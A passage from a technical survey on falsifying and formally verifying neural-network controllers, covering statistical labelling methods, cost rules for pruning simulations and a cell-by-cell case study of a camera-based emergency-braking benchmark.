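| 2,338.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.024% | 0 |
| 2,350 | 0 | 0 | 0.00003% | 0 |
| 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 2,338.4 feet, all 250,000 random simulations were safe, and so was every simulation in 46 of the 50 Part-X runs, but the other four runs found crashes. A search that skipped this starting set because all the random simulations were safe would have missed those crashes.

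No run at 2,338.5 feet found a crash, though in one the aircraft came within an inch of the ground. The interval for the failing share, which comes from the spread between the 50 runs and not from the theorems, includes zero, so failures may or may not exist. In such cases, Pedrielli and colleagues let the engineer decide whether to accept the remaining risk or continue sampling. At 2,400 feet, the evidence of safety is stronger than the absence of crashes alone suggests, because the aircraft never came lower than about 62 feet above the ground.

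In the journal version of *Part-X*, Pedrielli, Khandait and colleagues (2023) recommend using the estimated probability of undiscovered failures to decide when to stop testing. The estimate is probably better suited to that than to deciding which boxes to skip.

### Labels that allow one failure in twenty

In *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020) sort regions into safe, unsafe and unknown without assuming that the score is smooth. They typically simulate 100 random starts in a region, fit a surrogate of the score to half of them, and measure its errors on the other 50. For 95 per cent confidence, they use the 49th smallest error as a margin. They label the region safe if the surrogate's lowest prediction is above this margin, and unsafe if its highest prediction is below minus the margin. Otherwise they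 split the region, down to a minimum size. A poor surrogate tends to leave regions unknown, because its large errors make the margin wide.

This technique, *conformal inference*, guarantees that the score of another random start will fall within the margin of its prediction with at least 95 per cent probability. Even if every assumption holds, a safe label therefore allows for about one failing start in twenty, and a falsifier is looking for these unusual starts.

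The guarantee is also an average over all the samples the program might have drawn. The program keeps splitting regions and testing the parts until it can label them, and each test is another chance for a lucky sample to produce a wrong label. On a version of the mountain-car problem, it divided the starting set into 364 regions and labelled 88.7 per cent of the volume safe and the rest unsafe.

Fan and colleagues present it as an advantage that the level of confidence does not depend on the number of simulations, but each level requires a minimum number. On five problems with a blood-glucose simulator, they used only 10 simulations per region, which left five errors to rank. With five errors, their formula for 95 per cent confidence requires the sixth smallest, which does not exist, so no finite margin gives that confidence. They would have needed at least 38 simulations per region, yet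 they labelled the whole starting set safe on four of the five problems.

### Model checking a graph of recorded behaviour

Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, run a formal check before the search, but on a simplified copy of the controller's behaviour. Their program groups the states in recorded runs into clusters, which become the nodes of a graph. The edges show how often the recorded runs moved from one cluster to another. A separate network, the risk critic, learns to predict future safety costs, and the program marks a node as unsafe if its predicted risk is above a threshold.

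Storm, a probabilistic model checker, then calculates whether the controller has at least the required probability of reaching its goal without passing through an unsafe node. The calculation is rigorous for the graph, but the graph lacks any transition that the recorded runs did not include, and a cluster can contain states in which the controller takes different actions. The graph preserved the controller's action in just over 83 per cent of the clusters in one task, Navigation2, 51 per cent in a maze and 37 per cent in an insulin-dosing task.

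Le and colleagues warn that finding no violation in the graph does not prove the controller is safe. When the graph contains no violation, their program starts a search from the recorded states with the highest predicted risk. It estimates how familiar each situation is by comparing five networks trained to represent states and actions. Strong disagreement among the networks suggests that the data cover the situation poorly. If a state is too familiar, the program alters it in a direction where the controller's own value estimates are less reliable. It counts a violation when the risk critic's prediction exceeds a threshold.

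In the experiments, the guided search ran even when Storm had found violations. Storm found between 5 and 11 in each task. With a budget of 100 episodes, the guided search found 94 violations in the maze and 86 in Navigation2, more than either of two rival searches. In the standard insulin task, a rival called DRLFuzz found the most, 100, though its violations were closer to the recorded data.

These counts are weaker evidence than crash counts because each violation is a high prediction from a learned critic. The system also may not be able to reach the altered states from its normal starts. Simulating from an allowed start to the horizon would settle both points.

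A later test provides the clearest support for the warning. Le and colleagues added a safety shield that switches to a more cautious controller when the predicted risk is high. Storm then found no violations in the maze or Navigation2, but the guided search still found 63 in the maze and 57 in Navigation2.

Le and colleagues also state a theorem that the probability of missing a violation is at most δ. The theorem assumes that every unsafe run either appears in the graph or begins in a state already flagged as high-risk, which is close to assuming the conclusion. It also assumes that the critic is accurate for every state and action, and that the five networks detect unfamiliar situations except with probability δ. Even if these assumptions hold, the search would have to visit every flagged region, and a budget of 100 episodes does not guarantee that it will.

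### A graph that supports a proof

A graph can support a safety proof if all its approximations overestimate the danger. In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) build such a graph from cells that cover the whole state space, not only the states in recorded runs. For each cell, a sound network verifier finds every action the controller might take from any state in it. For each action, they consider every outcome that the physics allows and assume that the system moves to the most dangerous cell it could reach.

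In their small example, an agent on slippery ground moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three directions with probability 0.1. Suppose that the worst reachable cells have failure bounds of 0.2 above, 0.1 to the right, 0.05 to the left and 0 below. Moving up then has a bound of

0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.155,

while moving right has a bound of 0.095. If the verifier says that the controller might do either, the cell's bound is 0.155. Repeating this calculation over all the cells gives each one an upper limit on its probability of failure.

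The result depends on the model of the physics and its probabilities, not on which runs were recorded. Only a limit of zero certifies the cell, but a limit of one in a million still shows how little probability of failure a search would miss by skipping it.

### What each kind of evidence allows a search to skip

Certifying a cell lets a search skip the same work whether the proof is exact or uses an over-approximation. Marzari and colleagues list exact integer programming alongside faster bound propagation. The only advantage of an exact method here is that it leaves fewer safe cells uncertified. The scope of the proof matters more, because if a verifier shows only that the network picks no forbidden action in a cell, the search still has to simulate what happens afterwards.

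The order of the lower rows in this table is partly a matter of judgement, because conformal inference relies on weaker assumptions than a Gaussian process does but explicitly allows some failures.

| Evidence about a region | How a failure could still be there | What a search may do |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proof for all starts and disturbances up to the horizon | The model is wrong or the tool has a bug | Skip the region |
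| Sound upper limit on the probability of failure | The limit is above zero | Skip it if failures that rare are acceptable |
| Proof that uses an estimated constant or an assumed model error | The constant or the allowance is too small | Skip it for now, and return if any run exceeds the assumed value |
| Conformal inference | The chosen confidence allows some failures | Search it later |
| Gaussian process | The model expects the score to change too slowly | Sample it less often |
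| Simulations without a failure | The failures lie between the samples | Search it later, from new starts |
| Learned risk score, or no violation in a learned graph | The critic is wrong or the data lacks a transition | Use the result only to set the order |

When a method combines several kinds of evidence, the weakest determines what the search may skip. Even if a verifier proved that AlexNet recognises every picture in the region of uncertainty, the only evidence for skipping the starting conditions outside that region would be the samples that Breach used to draw its border.

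## How much search effort pruning can save

Skipping a region saves the simulations a falsifier would have run there. If the falsifier picks its starting points at random, a short calculation gives the exact saving.

### Random search

Let p be the probability that a random start fails and s the probability that it lies in a certified cell. The first failure then takes 1/p simulations on average. Certified cells contain no failures, so a falsifier that draws only from the other cells finds one with probability p/(1 − s) per simulation, and the average falls to

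(1 − s)/p.

In the one-variable example, suppose every start between −1 and 1 is equally likely. The starts at or below −0.75 fail, so p = 0.125 and random search needs 8 simulations on average. Interval arithmetic certified three of the four cells, so s = 0.75 and the average falls to 2. If instead one start in 10,000 fails and the certified cells hold 90 per cent of the probability, the average falls from 10,000 to 1,000.

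The analysis saves s/p simulations, so in the second case each percentage point it certifies saves 100. The last points save as many simulations as the first but usually take far more computation to certify, because they lie in small cells near the border with the failing starts.

### When the proof costs more than it saves

Suppose that one simulation costs c and the whole certification step costs C, both in seconds on the same machine or both in money. Certifying first pays, on average, only if

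C < s · c/p.

With one failure in 10,000, 90 per cent certified and one second per simulation, certification may take up to 9,000 seconds, or two and a half hours. Three changes can wipe out this allowance:

- A simulator that takes a millisecond cuts it to 9 seconds.
- If one start in 100 fails, it is 90 seconds.
- If loose bounds certify only 9 per cent of the starts, it is 15 minutes. The proof step may also run for longer in this case, since the tool keeps splitting cells.

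Proofs are more worthwhile when the simulator is slow. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) describes high-fidelity simulation as computationally demanding. If each run takes a minute, the proof in the same example could take more than six days and still save time overall.

Both tasks that König and colleagues studied fail the test. On MountainCarContinuous, their verifier took a median of 23 seconds on a graphics processor and certified 55.7 per cent of the starting regions on average. But failures were common, and if only a tenth of the starts failed, random search would need ten short simulations on average to find one. Certification would save fewer than six of them.

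On CartPole, one decision tree failed from 12 of 100 million random starts, so random search would need about 8.3 million simulations to find a failure. Certifying half of the starts would have saved about 4.2 million simulations, or more than an hour at a millisecond each, while the median verification took three minutes. But the starting set was a single box that the verifier could not certify, so the certified share s was zero and verification saved no simulations.

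The aircraft analysis by Clavière and colleagues certified 90.3 per cent of the starting states in 12 days on 24 processor cores. If one core can simulate an encounter in a millisecond, doing this analysis before a random search would reduce the total computing time only if fewer than about one start in 28 billion led to a collision. The rule doesn't count the value of the proof itself, which Clavière and colleagues wanted for its own sake.

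Because the saving is proportional to s, the rule also applies to single cells. Certifying a cell that holds probability q saves q/p simulations, regardless of the other cells. If an attempt takes time k and succeeds with probability r, it is worth making when k < r · q · c/p. With p at one in 10,000 and one-second simulations, certifying a cell that holds a thousandth of the probability saves 10 seconds. Halving the cell along three variables gives eight pieces, each of which would save 1.25 seconds. If every attempt takes two seconds, the tool should try the whole cell if the attempt has at least a one-in-five chance of success, but leave the pieces to the falsifier.

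The rule is awkward to use because p is unknown before the search starts. One way around this is to simulate until the runs have used as much compute as certification would, and only then certify. If failures are common, the search will probably have found one by then. On average, this plan uses at most twice as much compute as the better of two alternatives, certifying at once or never certifying.

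### Estimating how often the controller fails

An engineer may want to know p itself. The usual estimate is the share of n random simulations that fail, and its variance is p(1 − p)/n. With certified cells, the program can simulate only starts from the rest of the space and multiply the failing share by 1 − s. The variance becomes p(1 − s − p)/n, which is smaller by the factor

(1 − s − p)/(1 − p).

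In the four-cell example, the factor is 0.125/0.875, or one seventh. For rare failures, it is close to 1 − s. For example, it is 0.0999 when p is one in 10,000 and s is 0.9.

Estimating the probability of failure takes many more simulations than finding one failure, so pruning can save more. *Accelerated Monte Carlo estimation of exceedance probabilities under monotonicity constraints* (Bousquet, 2010) gives the rule of thumb that a good estimate of a probability near 10^−q takes at least 10^(q+2) simulations. For a probability of one in 10,000, that means a million simulations, which give a typical error of about 10 per cent. Certifying 90 per cent of the starts as safe reduces this to about 100,000. The saving is 100 times as large as in the search for a first failure. At one second per simulation, the proof can therefore take about ten days before it uses more time than it saves, compared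 with two and a half hours for that search.

The variance factor is a special case of a result that Bousquet proved for monotone models, in which making any input worse can never make the outcome better. A safe run of such a model therefore proves that all milder inputs are safe, and a failing run proves that all harsher inputs fail. Bousquet tested the method on a simplified model of a river that may overflow its dike, with two or four uncertain inputs. The table gives the standard deviation of the estimate as a percentage of its mean, over 100 repetitions.

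| Uncertain inputs | Simulations | Random sampling | With settled regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 134% | 6% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 60% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 200 | 70% | 35% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 31% | 20% |

Random sampling would need about 500 times as many runs to match the method with two inputs and 200 simulations, but only about 2.4 times as many with four inputs and 1,000 simulations. After those simulations, the gap between the proved bounds on p was 5.6 per cent of p in the two-input model and three times p in the four-input model. A learned controller is also unlikely to be monotone. For example, a network may brake in time for an obstacle 40 metres away but fail to detect the same obstacle at 45 metres.

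*Symbolic Parallel Adaptive Importance Sampling for Probabilistic Program Analysis* (Luo, Filieri and Zhou, 2020) describes an earlier program, qCoral, that does not require monotonicity. qCoral uses interval methods to sort boxes of program inputs into those where an event always happens, never happens or may happen, and it samples only the last kind. It estimates the event's probability within each of these boxes separately and weights the result by the box's probability. Smaller boxes leave less to estimate, but each sampled box needs its own simulations.

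The method needs the exact probability of every box. This is easy to calculate if the inputs are independent, but there is usually no formula if they are correlated, and any error in s directly causes an error in the estimate. The computation needed to find the boxes also grows exponentially with the number of variables. Luo and colleagues therefore use *importance sampling*, which samples more often where the event is likely and gives each occurrence less weight to compensate.

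### Falsifiers that already avoid safe starts

Few falsifiers draw their starts at random, so 1/p is often the wrong baseline. Suppose a guided falsifier needs N simulations on average and runs a share g of them in cells that an analysis could certify. Skipping those cells saves at most gN simulations, so pruning reduces the total effort only if certification takes less effort than gNc. For random search, g = s and N = 1/p, which gives the earlier rule. A guided search may save less than gN, because it also uses the results from safe cells to choose where to search next.

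The yearly ARCH-COMP competition shows how small N can be. The table gives the 2025 results for its four problems with neural-network controllers, from *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026). Each tool had ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations, and the numbers are averages over the successful attempts. FReaK, the falsifier that learns a linear surrogate, did best among the competition tools on all four problems.

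| Problem | Random search | FReaK |
|---|---|---|
| NN | 38.6 | 2.0 |
| NNβ | no failure found | 30.9 |
| NNx | no failure found | 192.3 |
| SC | no failure found | 45.1 |

The first three are different requirements for a magnet that a neural network keeps levitating. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) also uses this system as its test case. SC is a steam condenser with a recurrent network. The falsifiers vary an input signal over time instead of the starting state, but the same reasoning applies to the set of possible signals.

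On NN, an analysis would have to certify about 95 per cent of the probability to bring random search down to FReaK's two simulations. On NNβ, 15,000 random simulations found no failure, so p is probably below one in 5,000. If p were exactly one in 5,000 and an analysis could certify 90 per cent of the signals, certification would be worthwhile under the random-search rule as long as it took no more effort than 4,500 simulations. Compared with FReaK, certification could save at most 30 simulations.

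Because FReaK analyses only its surrogate, it gets directions for the search without having to pay for a proof about the real system.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues also tested their own falsifier, in which a language model proposes each input based on the signal names and the requirement. It found a failure in NNx with its first simulation in all ten attempts. It succeeded only once on NN and never on NNβ or SC, though they allowed it only 100 simulations per attempt instead of 1,500. The number of simulations that certification could save on NNx therefore depends heavily on which falsifier an engineer would otherwise use. It could save up to 191 with FReaK and none with the language model.

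Guided search also works when the starting state varies. *NExG* (Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala, 2022) trains a network to predict what change in the starting state will move a later state in a chosen direction. Its program simulates a run, uses the network to find a new start that should bring the run nearer to the unsafe set, and repeats. It generally needed far fewer runs than S-TaLiRo on systems with neural-network controllers and up to six state variables. A search guided toward the unsafe set in this way spends little time in cells that are easy to certify.

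Pruning also saves less when guided methods estimate p. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) reports estimates that settled within 1,000 simulations on every test problem, several orders of magnitude fewer than plain random sampling needed. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that importance sampling can learn to draw from a distribution close to that of the failures. According to Corso and colleagues, a perfect match would reduce the variance of the estimate to zero. Such a sampler would never visit a certified cell, so pruning would save it no simulations.

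Certification and guidance tend to remove the same starts and leave the difficult ones. A cell is easy to certify when its trajectories stay far from the unsafe region, and those trajectories also have high robustness scores, so a falsifier guided by the scores already searches elsewhere. If one start in 10,000 fails (p) and 90 per cent of the space is certified (s), 999 of every 1,000 uncertified starts are still safe. For half of them to fail, an analysis would have to certify 99.98 per cent of the space.

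Certification should help a guided search most when the robustness score is misleading. Suppose a large group of starts all miss the obstacle by 10 centimetres, while the real failures lie in a small region surrounded by starts with high scores. A falsifier that follows the score will use most of its budget on the near misses, so g is close to 1, and certifying them would free almost all of that budget. But these cells are hard to certify, because the proof fails if its bounds are more than 10 centimetres too loose.

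### If there is no failure to find

When the controller is safe, 1/p is infinite, so the search runs until a stopping rule ends it, and the saving from pruning depends on that rule.

With a fixed number of simulations, certification makes the search more thorough rather than faster, because the falsifier runs the same number of simulations on fewer cells. In the first section, 5,000 random starts had a 61 per cent chance of missing a failure that affects one start in 10,000. If 90 per cent of the starts are certified, that failure affects one in 1,000 of the rest, and 5,000 simulations on those have a 0.7 per cent chance of missing it (0.999 to the power 5,000).

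An engineer may instead want to stop once the failure probability is below some ε with confidence γ. *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification* (2022) gives the number of random runs this takes, all of which have to be safe:

N ≥ ln(1 − γ)/ln(1 − ε).

For ε at one in 10,000 and 95 per cent confidence, N is 29,956. If 90 per cent of the starts are certified, the failure probability among the remaining starts only has to be below one in 1,000, which takes 2,995 runs to show. If the analysis certifies 99.99 per cent of the starts, no runs are needed, because p could not exceed ε even if every remaining start failed.

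Some falsifiers have a separate budget for each cell, so certifying a cell saves its whole budget. Simulation alone can never settle every cell.

### Timed comparisons

No published experiment on a learned controller seems to compare search alone with search after certification using the same total time, including the time spent on the proof. The ARCH-COMP competition results don't provide this comparison, because none of the tools in the table certifies anything before searching. The competition also compares numbers of simulations rather than running times, since participants use different computers and software versions.

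Tsujio and colleagues' comparison of RampoNN with S-TaLiRo comes closest. Each tool had three hours per run, which for RampoNN included its reachability analysis. But the controllers were hand-written code. Tsujio and colleagues also took the neural model of the physics as given, so the three hours seem to leave out the time needed to simulate its training data and train it.

The task also favoured pruning. Tsujio and colleagues wanted to find every sequence of code paths that can lead to a failure, and S-TaLiRo had to search each sequence separately. Four paths at each of ten steps give about a million sequences, so three hours allow about a hundredth of a second for each. A test that stopped at the first failure could have given a quite different result. The ReLU version of RampoNN had loose bounds, so it still had to search nearly the whole tree after running the analysis.

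Kochdumper and colleagues timed searches for failing runs that used a reachable set to choose a starting point, in two systems without learned controllers. On a quadrotor model with 12 state variables, the search took 0.13 seconds, compared with an average of 10.4 seconds for S-TaLiRo. On a system with two variables, the times were 0.12 and 0.38 seconds. The shorter time in each pair covers only the optimisation and leaves out the time spent computing the reachable set beforehand. The whole procedure is faster only if computing that set takes less than about 10.3 seconds for the quadrotor and 0.26 seconds for the smaller system.

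König and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on learned controllers, but it tested retraining rather than the search for failures. On MountainCarContinuous, one version of their program started half of its training runs from states that the verifier could not certify, while the other chose all its starting states at random. The first produced a fully certified controller in 53 of 60 attempts and the second in 46. This suggests that uncertified regions are useful places to look. The comparison cannot show whether finding them is worth the computation, because both versions ran the verifier after every round of training.

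A fair test for learned controllers would count the time spent on the proof, as Czech and colleagues did for software. It would run the same falsifier twice on the same machine for the same total time, with part of that time used for certification in one run. König and colleagues' nearly perfect CartPole tree would be a good subject because its failures are rare and it has only four state variables. But someone would first have to certify at least part of its starting set for all 200 steps.

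## Emergency braking from camera images, settled cell by cell

The braking car in the earlier sections comes from a benchmark used in three studies. Cai and colleagues introduced it in 2024 and left 3,868 of its 10,000 cells unresolved. In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues used CLIPPER to settle 1,116 of those. Later that month, *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) settled every cell. Together, the studies give an unusually full record of what simulation found, what proof added and how much effort the proof took.

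### The car and its pictures

Each cell of the 100 by 100 grid covers 0.6 metres of distance and 0.3 metres per second of speed. Twenty times a second, the controller outputs a braking command between 0 and 1. According to the constants that Akinwande and colleagues read from the released model, the car decelerates at 2.53 metres per second squared without braking, and full braking adds another 5.40. Their horizon of 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds, is just long enough for the fastest car to stop without braking.

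No equation gives the camera picture for a given state, so Cai and colleagues replaced the camera with a generator, a network trained to produce a grey picture of 32 by 32 pixels from the distance and four random numbers. The controller estimates the distance from the picture and uses this estimate and the car's true speed to choose a command.

The four random numbers represent the disturbances and can change at every step. The analysis restricts each to between −0.01 and 0.01. But the paper's appendix says they are drawn from a standard normal distribution, in which case all four would fall in that range only about four times in a billion. The proofs therefore cover very little variation in the picture at each distance.

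All the verdicts on this benchmark apply to a generator, not a real camera. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world.

### Proofs over three steps at a time

Cai and colleagues first ran 5,000 simulations from random starts in each cell, or 50 million in all. They found crashes in 3,463 cells, which left 6,537 that might be proved safe.

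For the proof, they worked out which cells can lead to which. They joined up to three copies of the generator, controller and physics into one network, with one copy per time step, and used the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN to bound where a car starting in each cell could be after those steps. Simulations supplied a first guess at the range of cells reached, and the program widened it until the verifier could prove that it included every cell the car could reach. Tracing these links backward from the obstacle gives every cell that might lead to a crash, and the remaining cells are safe over any time horizon.

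The table shows how many cells they certified with one, two and three steps between roundings to whole cells, for controllers that act at different rates. (The appendix prints the 5 Hz and 20 Hz results under each other's labels, but the main text has them right.)

| Controller | Falsified | Certified, 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | Unresolved after 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Hz | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
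| 10 Hz | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| 5 Hz | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |

The number of certified cells depends almost entirely on the time between roundings. Rounding every tenth of a second gives 384 certified cells with two steps at 20 Hz and 390 with one step at 10 Hz. Rounding every fifth of a second gives 2,892 or 2,859, depending on the control rate. A slower controller crashes from slightly more cells but is much easier to certify, because the car moves further between roundings and each rounding matters less.

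The joined network was too slow to analyse beyond three steps. The three-step analysis took 374 GPU-hours. The two later studies quote this figure for the 20 Hz controller, although the appendix gives it for the 10 Hz one.

### Cells that are safe without brakes

Akinwande and colleagues tried three methods on the 3,868 unresolved cells, and the most successful one ignores the network. Since the braking command cannot be negative, the car always slows by at least 2.53 metres per second every second. From speed v, it travels at most about

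v²/(2 × 2.53) + 0.025v

metres before it stops. (The second term is there because the model moves the car at its old speed for the whole of each step.) If this is less than the shortest distance in a cell when v is the highest speed in it, every start in the cell is safe, whatever the controller does.

The example cell from earlier covers distances from 20.4 to 21.0 metres and speeds from 9.9 to 10.2 metres per second. At 10.2 metres per second the car could travel 20.8 metres, more than the cell's minimum of 20.4, so the cell just fails the test. The next cell out, from 21.0 to 21.6 metres, passes.

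The stopping-distance test takes microseconds per cell and settled 1,105 of the 3,868 cells. The other two methods bound the network. Bounding it step by step settled 44 cells, and bounding it over the unrolled loop settled 9. The stopping-distance test had already settled most of these, so bounding the network added only 11 cells, bringing the total to 1,116. The experiments on this benchmark took 120 GPU-hours.

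Applying the formula to the whole grid with the rounded constants gives 3,776 cells that are safe without brakes. This figure is not a published result, but the published counts support it. In the later study, Akinwande and colleagues credit 3,774 cells to their backward analysis, including all 2,669 that Cai and colleagues had certified. Adding the 1,105 cells from the stopping-distance test to those 2,669 also gives 3,774.

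In every cell that Cai and colleagues certified at 20 Hz, the car would very likely stop in time even with its brakes disconnected. If so, those proofs are no evidence of how well the controller brakes. The result at 10 Hz is more informative because nearly 2,000 of the 5,739 certified cells must depend on the brakes.

The opposite calculation finds the crashes that no controller could prevent. Full braking from the first step slows the car by 7.93 metres per second every second, and about 3,320 cells contain at least one starting point from which the car still crashes. This leaves about 2,900 cells where the outcome depends on the network. For speeds from 9.9 to 10.2 metres per second, these cells cover distances from 7.2 to 21.0 metres.

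Dreossi and colleagues had to estimate a similar border by simulation. For this car, two formulas are enough to find the border, because braking harder at any step can only shorten the distance travelled.

### Settling the rest

After the stopping-distance test, 2,763 of the 3,868 cells were still in question. Akinwande and colleagues settled them with a procedure that applies several methods to each cell:

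1. Simulate 5,000 random starts, then run a further search targeted at failures. Repeat any crash in higher-precision arithmetic, and mark the cell as falsified if the crash is confirmed.
2. If there is no crash, bound the reachable states step by step until the highest possible speed falls to zero or the lowest possible distance does.
3. If the bounds are too loose, tighten them by adjusting their slopes and by splitting the cell.
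4. Bound several steps at once on the parts that are still unproved.
5. For what remains, carry the forward bounds to an intermediate step and show by backward analysis that no crash is reachable from there.

The table gives the number of cells that each method decided, along with results for a colour version of the benchmark.

| Method | Grey images | Share | Colour images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation (falsified) | 3,464 | 34.6% | 3,498 |
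| Forward bounds | 2,208 | 22.1% | 305 |
| Tighter bounds and splitting | 551 | 5.5% | 156 |
| Several steps at once | 3 | 0.03% | 0 |
| Backward analysis | 3,774 | 37.7% | 4,216 |
| Unresolved | 0 | 0% | 1,825 |

On the grey images, this makes 6,536 certified cells and 3,464 falsified ones. In the CLIPPER paper, the same researchers had expected the remaining cells to need case splits on the signs of the controller's ReLU inputs, but they settled all of them without such splits. Dividing each cell into at most 36 smaller boxes was enough for all but three, for which they used 144.

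The word "certified" needs a caveat because the program computes its bounds in 32-bit arithmetic, and Akinwande and colleagues do not claim that the proofs are sound against rounding errors in the bounding software.

The whole run took 1,043 GPU-hours on an H100, a graphics processor for data centres. About 1,030 of those hours were spent on the 3,868 cells that Cai and colleagues had left open, an average of 16 minutes each. The procedure certified 3,867 of them and falsified one, where simulation found the failure. Nearly all the computing time therefore went into certifying cells. An engineer who wanted only a list of failures could have stopped after the first round of simulation and missed one of the 3,464 falsified cells.

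That single cell still matters to anyone relying on the map, because it had passed 5,000 simulations in the first study. Without the proofs, nobody could have told it apart from the 3,867 safe cells around it.

### If the proofs had come first

Both complete passes over the grid ran simulations first, which spared the verifier more than 3,400 hopeless proof attempts. The published figures also allow an estimate of the opposite order. Akinwande and colleagues certified the 2,669 cells from the first study in under 10 GPU-hours. Had Cai and colleagues been able to do this before simulating, they could have skipped

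2,669 × 5,000 = 13,345,000

simulations, or 27 per cent of their 50 million. Nobody has run this experiment, and the calculation assumes that the program could have picked out those cells without wasting time on harder ones.

By the break-even rule, spending 10 GPU-hours on proofs to avoid 13.3 million simulations saves time only if each simulation takes more than 2.7 milliseconds of GPU time. A GPU can simulate thousands of cars at once with networks this small, so each simulation probably takes less than that. If so, proving those cells with a network verifier would have taken more GPU time than it saved.

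The stopping-distance formula certifies about 3,774 cells with almost no computation and would have avoided 18.9 million simulations, or 38 per cent, however fast the simulator. The full-braking formula removes about 3,320 more cells, because it already gives a starting state in each that leads to a crash. That would leave about 2,900 cells and 14.5 million simulations, before any computation to bound a neural network.

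Neither order makes much difference to finding a first crash, because about one random start in three crashes and a falsifier needs about three simulations on average. No amount of braking could have prevented most of these crashes, so they don't reveal mistakes by the controller. Only about 145 falsified cells contain no unavoidable crashes. These cells make up 1.5 per cent of the grid but 5 per cent of the cells between the two formulas, so pruning helps more in a search for the controller's own mistakes than in a search for any crash.

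Simulations can also direct the proofs without covering every cell. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* describes a program that does this for a similar braking system and three other tasks. The program runs only 1,000 simulations over the whole starting set and fits a Gaussian process to the robustness scores. It ranks cells by their size and by how likely a proof seems, and splits a cell without attempting a proof if the predicted score is too close to zero for its sign to be clear. Every certificate still comes from a sound analysis, so a poor prediction can only slow the program down. On a CartPole task with four state variables, the method left 8 per cent of the starting set unresolved after 800 seconds, compared with 22 per cent when the program split every cell along all four variables.

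### Colour images and a moving sun

Cai and colleagues also released a generator of colour pictures, but the proof problem it produced was too large for an H100 GPU's memory. Akinwande and colleagues trained a replacement with 28,591 parameters, down from 3.86 million. It takes the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees, in place of random numbers with no set meaning, so a certificate for it covers a range of conditions that an engineer can identify.

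The analysis lets the sun's height change freely at every step, so the light may jump from dawn to noon in a twentieth of a second. This makes the guarantee for a certified cell stronger, but a crash in a falsified cell may depend on such jumps, so it is worth checking whether the crash also occurs under a steady sun.

After 550 GPU-hours, the procedure had certified 4,677 cells, falsified 3,498 and left 1,825 unresolved. It had not yet reached 1,822 of the unresolved cells, so they are not evidence that the method fails. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that the full grid would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

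The paper describes the result as settling over 80 per cent of the state space. If the car's physics is the same as in the grey version, most of that 80 per cent consists of cells that are safe without brakes or contain an unavoidable crash. Of the roughly 2,900 cells where the network matters, the procedure had settled about 1,080, or 37 per cent.

These results also depend on a simplified controller. The original colour controller estimates distance with transformer-style attention layers, which are hard to bound tightly. Akinwande and colleagues used a convolutional network instead and compared three designs on the same block of cells, allowing 10 GPU-hours for each.

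| Distance estimator | Parameters | Cells certified | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 m |
| Small attention network | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 m |
| Attention network of the original size | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.166 m |

The most accurate design was by far the slowest to certify. An engineer who chose the controller with the most certified cells would get one that misjudges distances by more than twice as much as the most accurate design.

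### How close the generators are to the camera

Akinwande and colleagues tested the generators on pictures from CARLA, a driving simulator, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures. The first study's grey generator, which was used for the fully settled grid, scored 0.449, and their own grey model scored 0.713. In colour, the older generator scored 0.489 and the new one 0.823. The older generators got the average brightness about right but lost the shapes in the scene. Part of the gap may come from the data, since the new colour model was trained on the same set of simulated drives that the test pictures came from, while the older generators' training data is unpublished.

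*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* measures how far the car would stray more directly than a similarity score does. For its own braking system, it compares runs controlled by generated pictures with runs controlled by CARLA's camera frames. The average difference was 5.3 per cent of the state range for a generator with random inputs and 4.5 per cent for one without. On a range of 60 metres, 5 per cent is 3 metres, or five grid cells. If the error here is similar, using camera frames instead of generated pictures could move the border between safe and crashing starts by several cells, even though the proofs locate it to within one cell.

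## What the combined result proves

Suppose a program has sorted all the cells into certified, falsified and unresolved ones. Any failing run of the controller must start in a falsified or unresolved cell, because a certificate rules out failing runs from anywhere inside its cell. So if every cell is certified, no run fails.

This argument, and the use of simulations alongside it, rests on five premises:

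1. The cells cover every starting state.
2. Each certificate is sound.
3. Each certificate covers all permitted disturbances.
4. The proofs and the simulations use the same model, safety requirement, horizon and time steps.
5. Every counterexample fails again when someone replays it.

### When a premise is false

Gaps between the cells can be large or small. In the one-variable example, where the next state is x − ReLU(x) and states at or below −0.75 are unsafe, interval arithmetic certified three of the four cells. If a script omits the fourth, [−1, −0.5], from the list, every listed cell has a certificate, yet one start in eight fails. The three certificates are correct, but they don't show that the controller is safe from every start. Rounding can also leave a much narrower gap. A computer stores 0.6 only approximately, so if a program calculates the shared edge of two cells in two ways,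 a sliver between them may belong to neither.

If a certificate is unsound, the claim about its own cell is also false. For example, the cell [−0.75, −0.5] contains exactly one failing start, −0.75, but a tool that rounds the lower bound on the next state from −0.75 to −0.7499 will still certify the cell.

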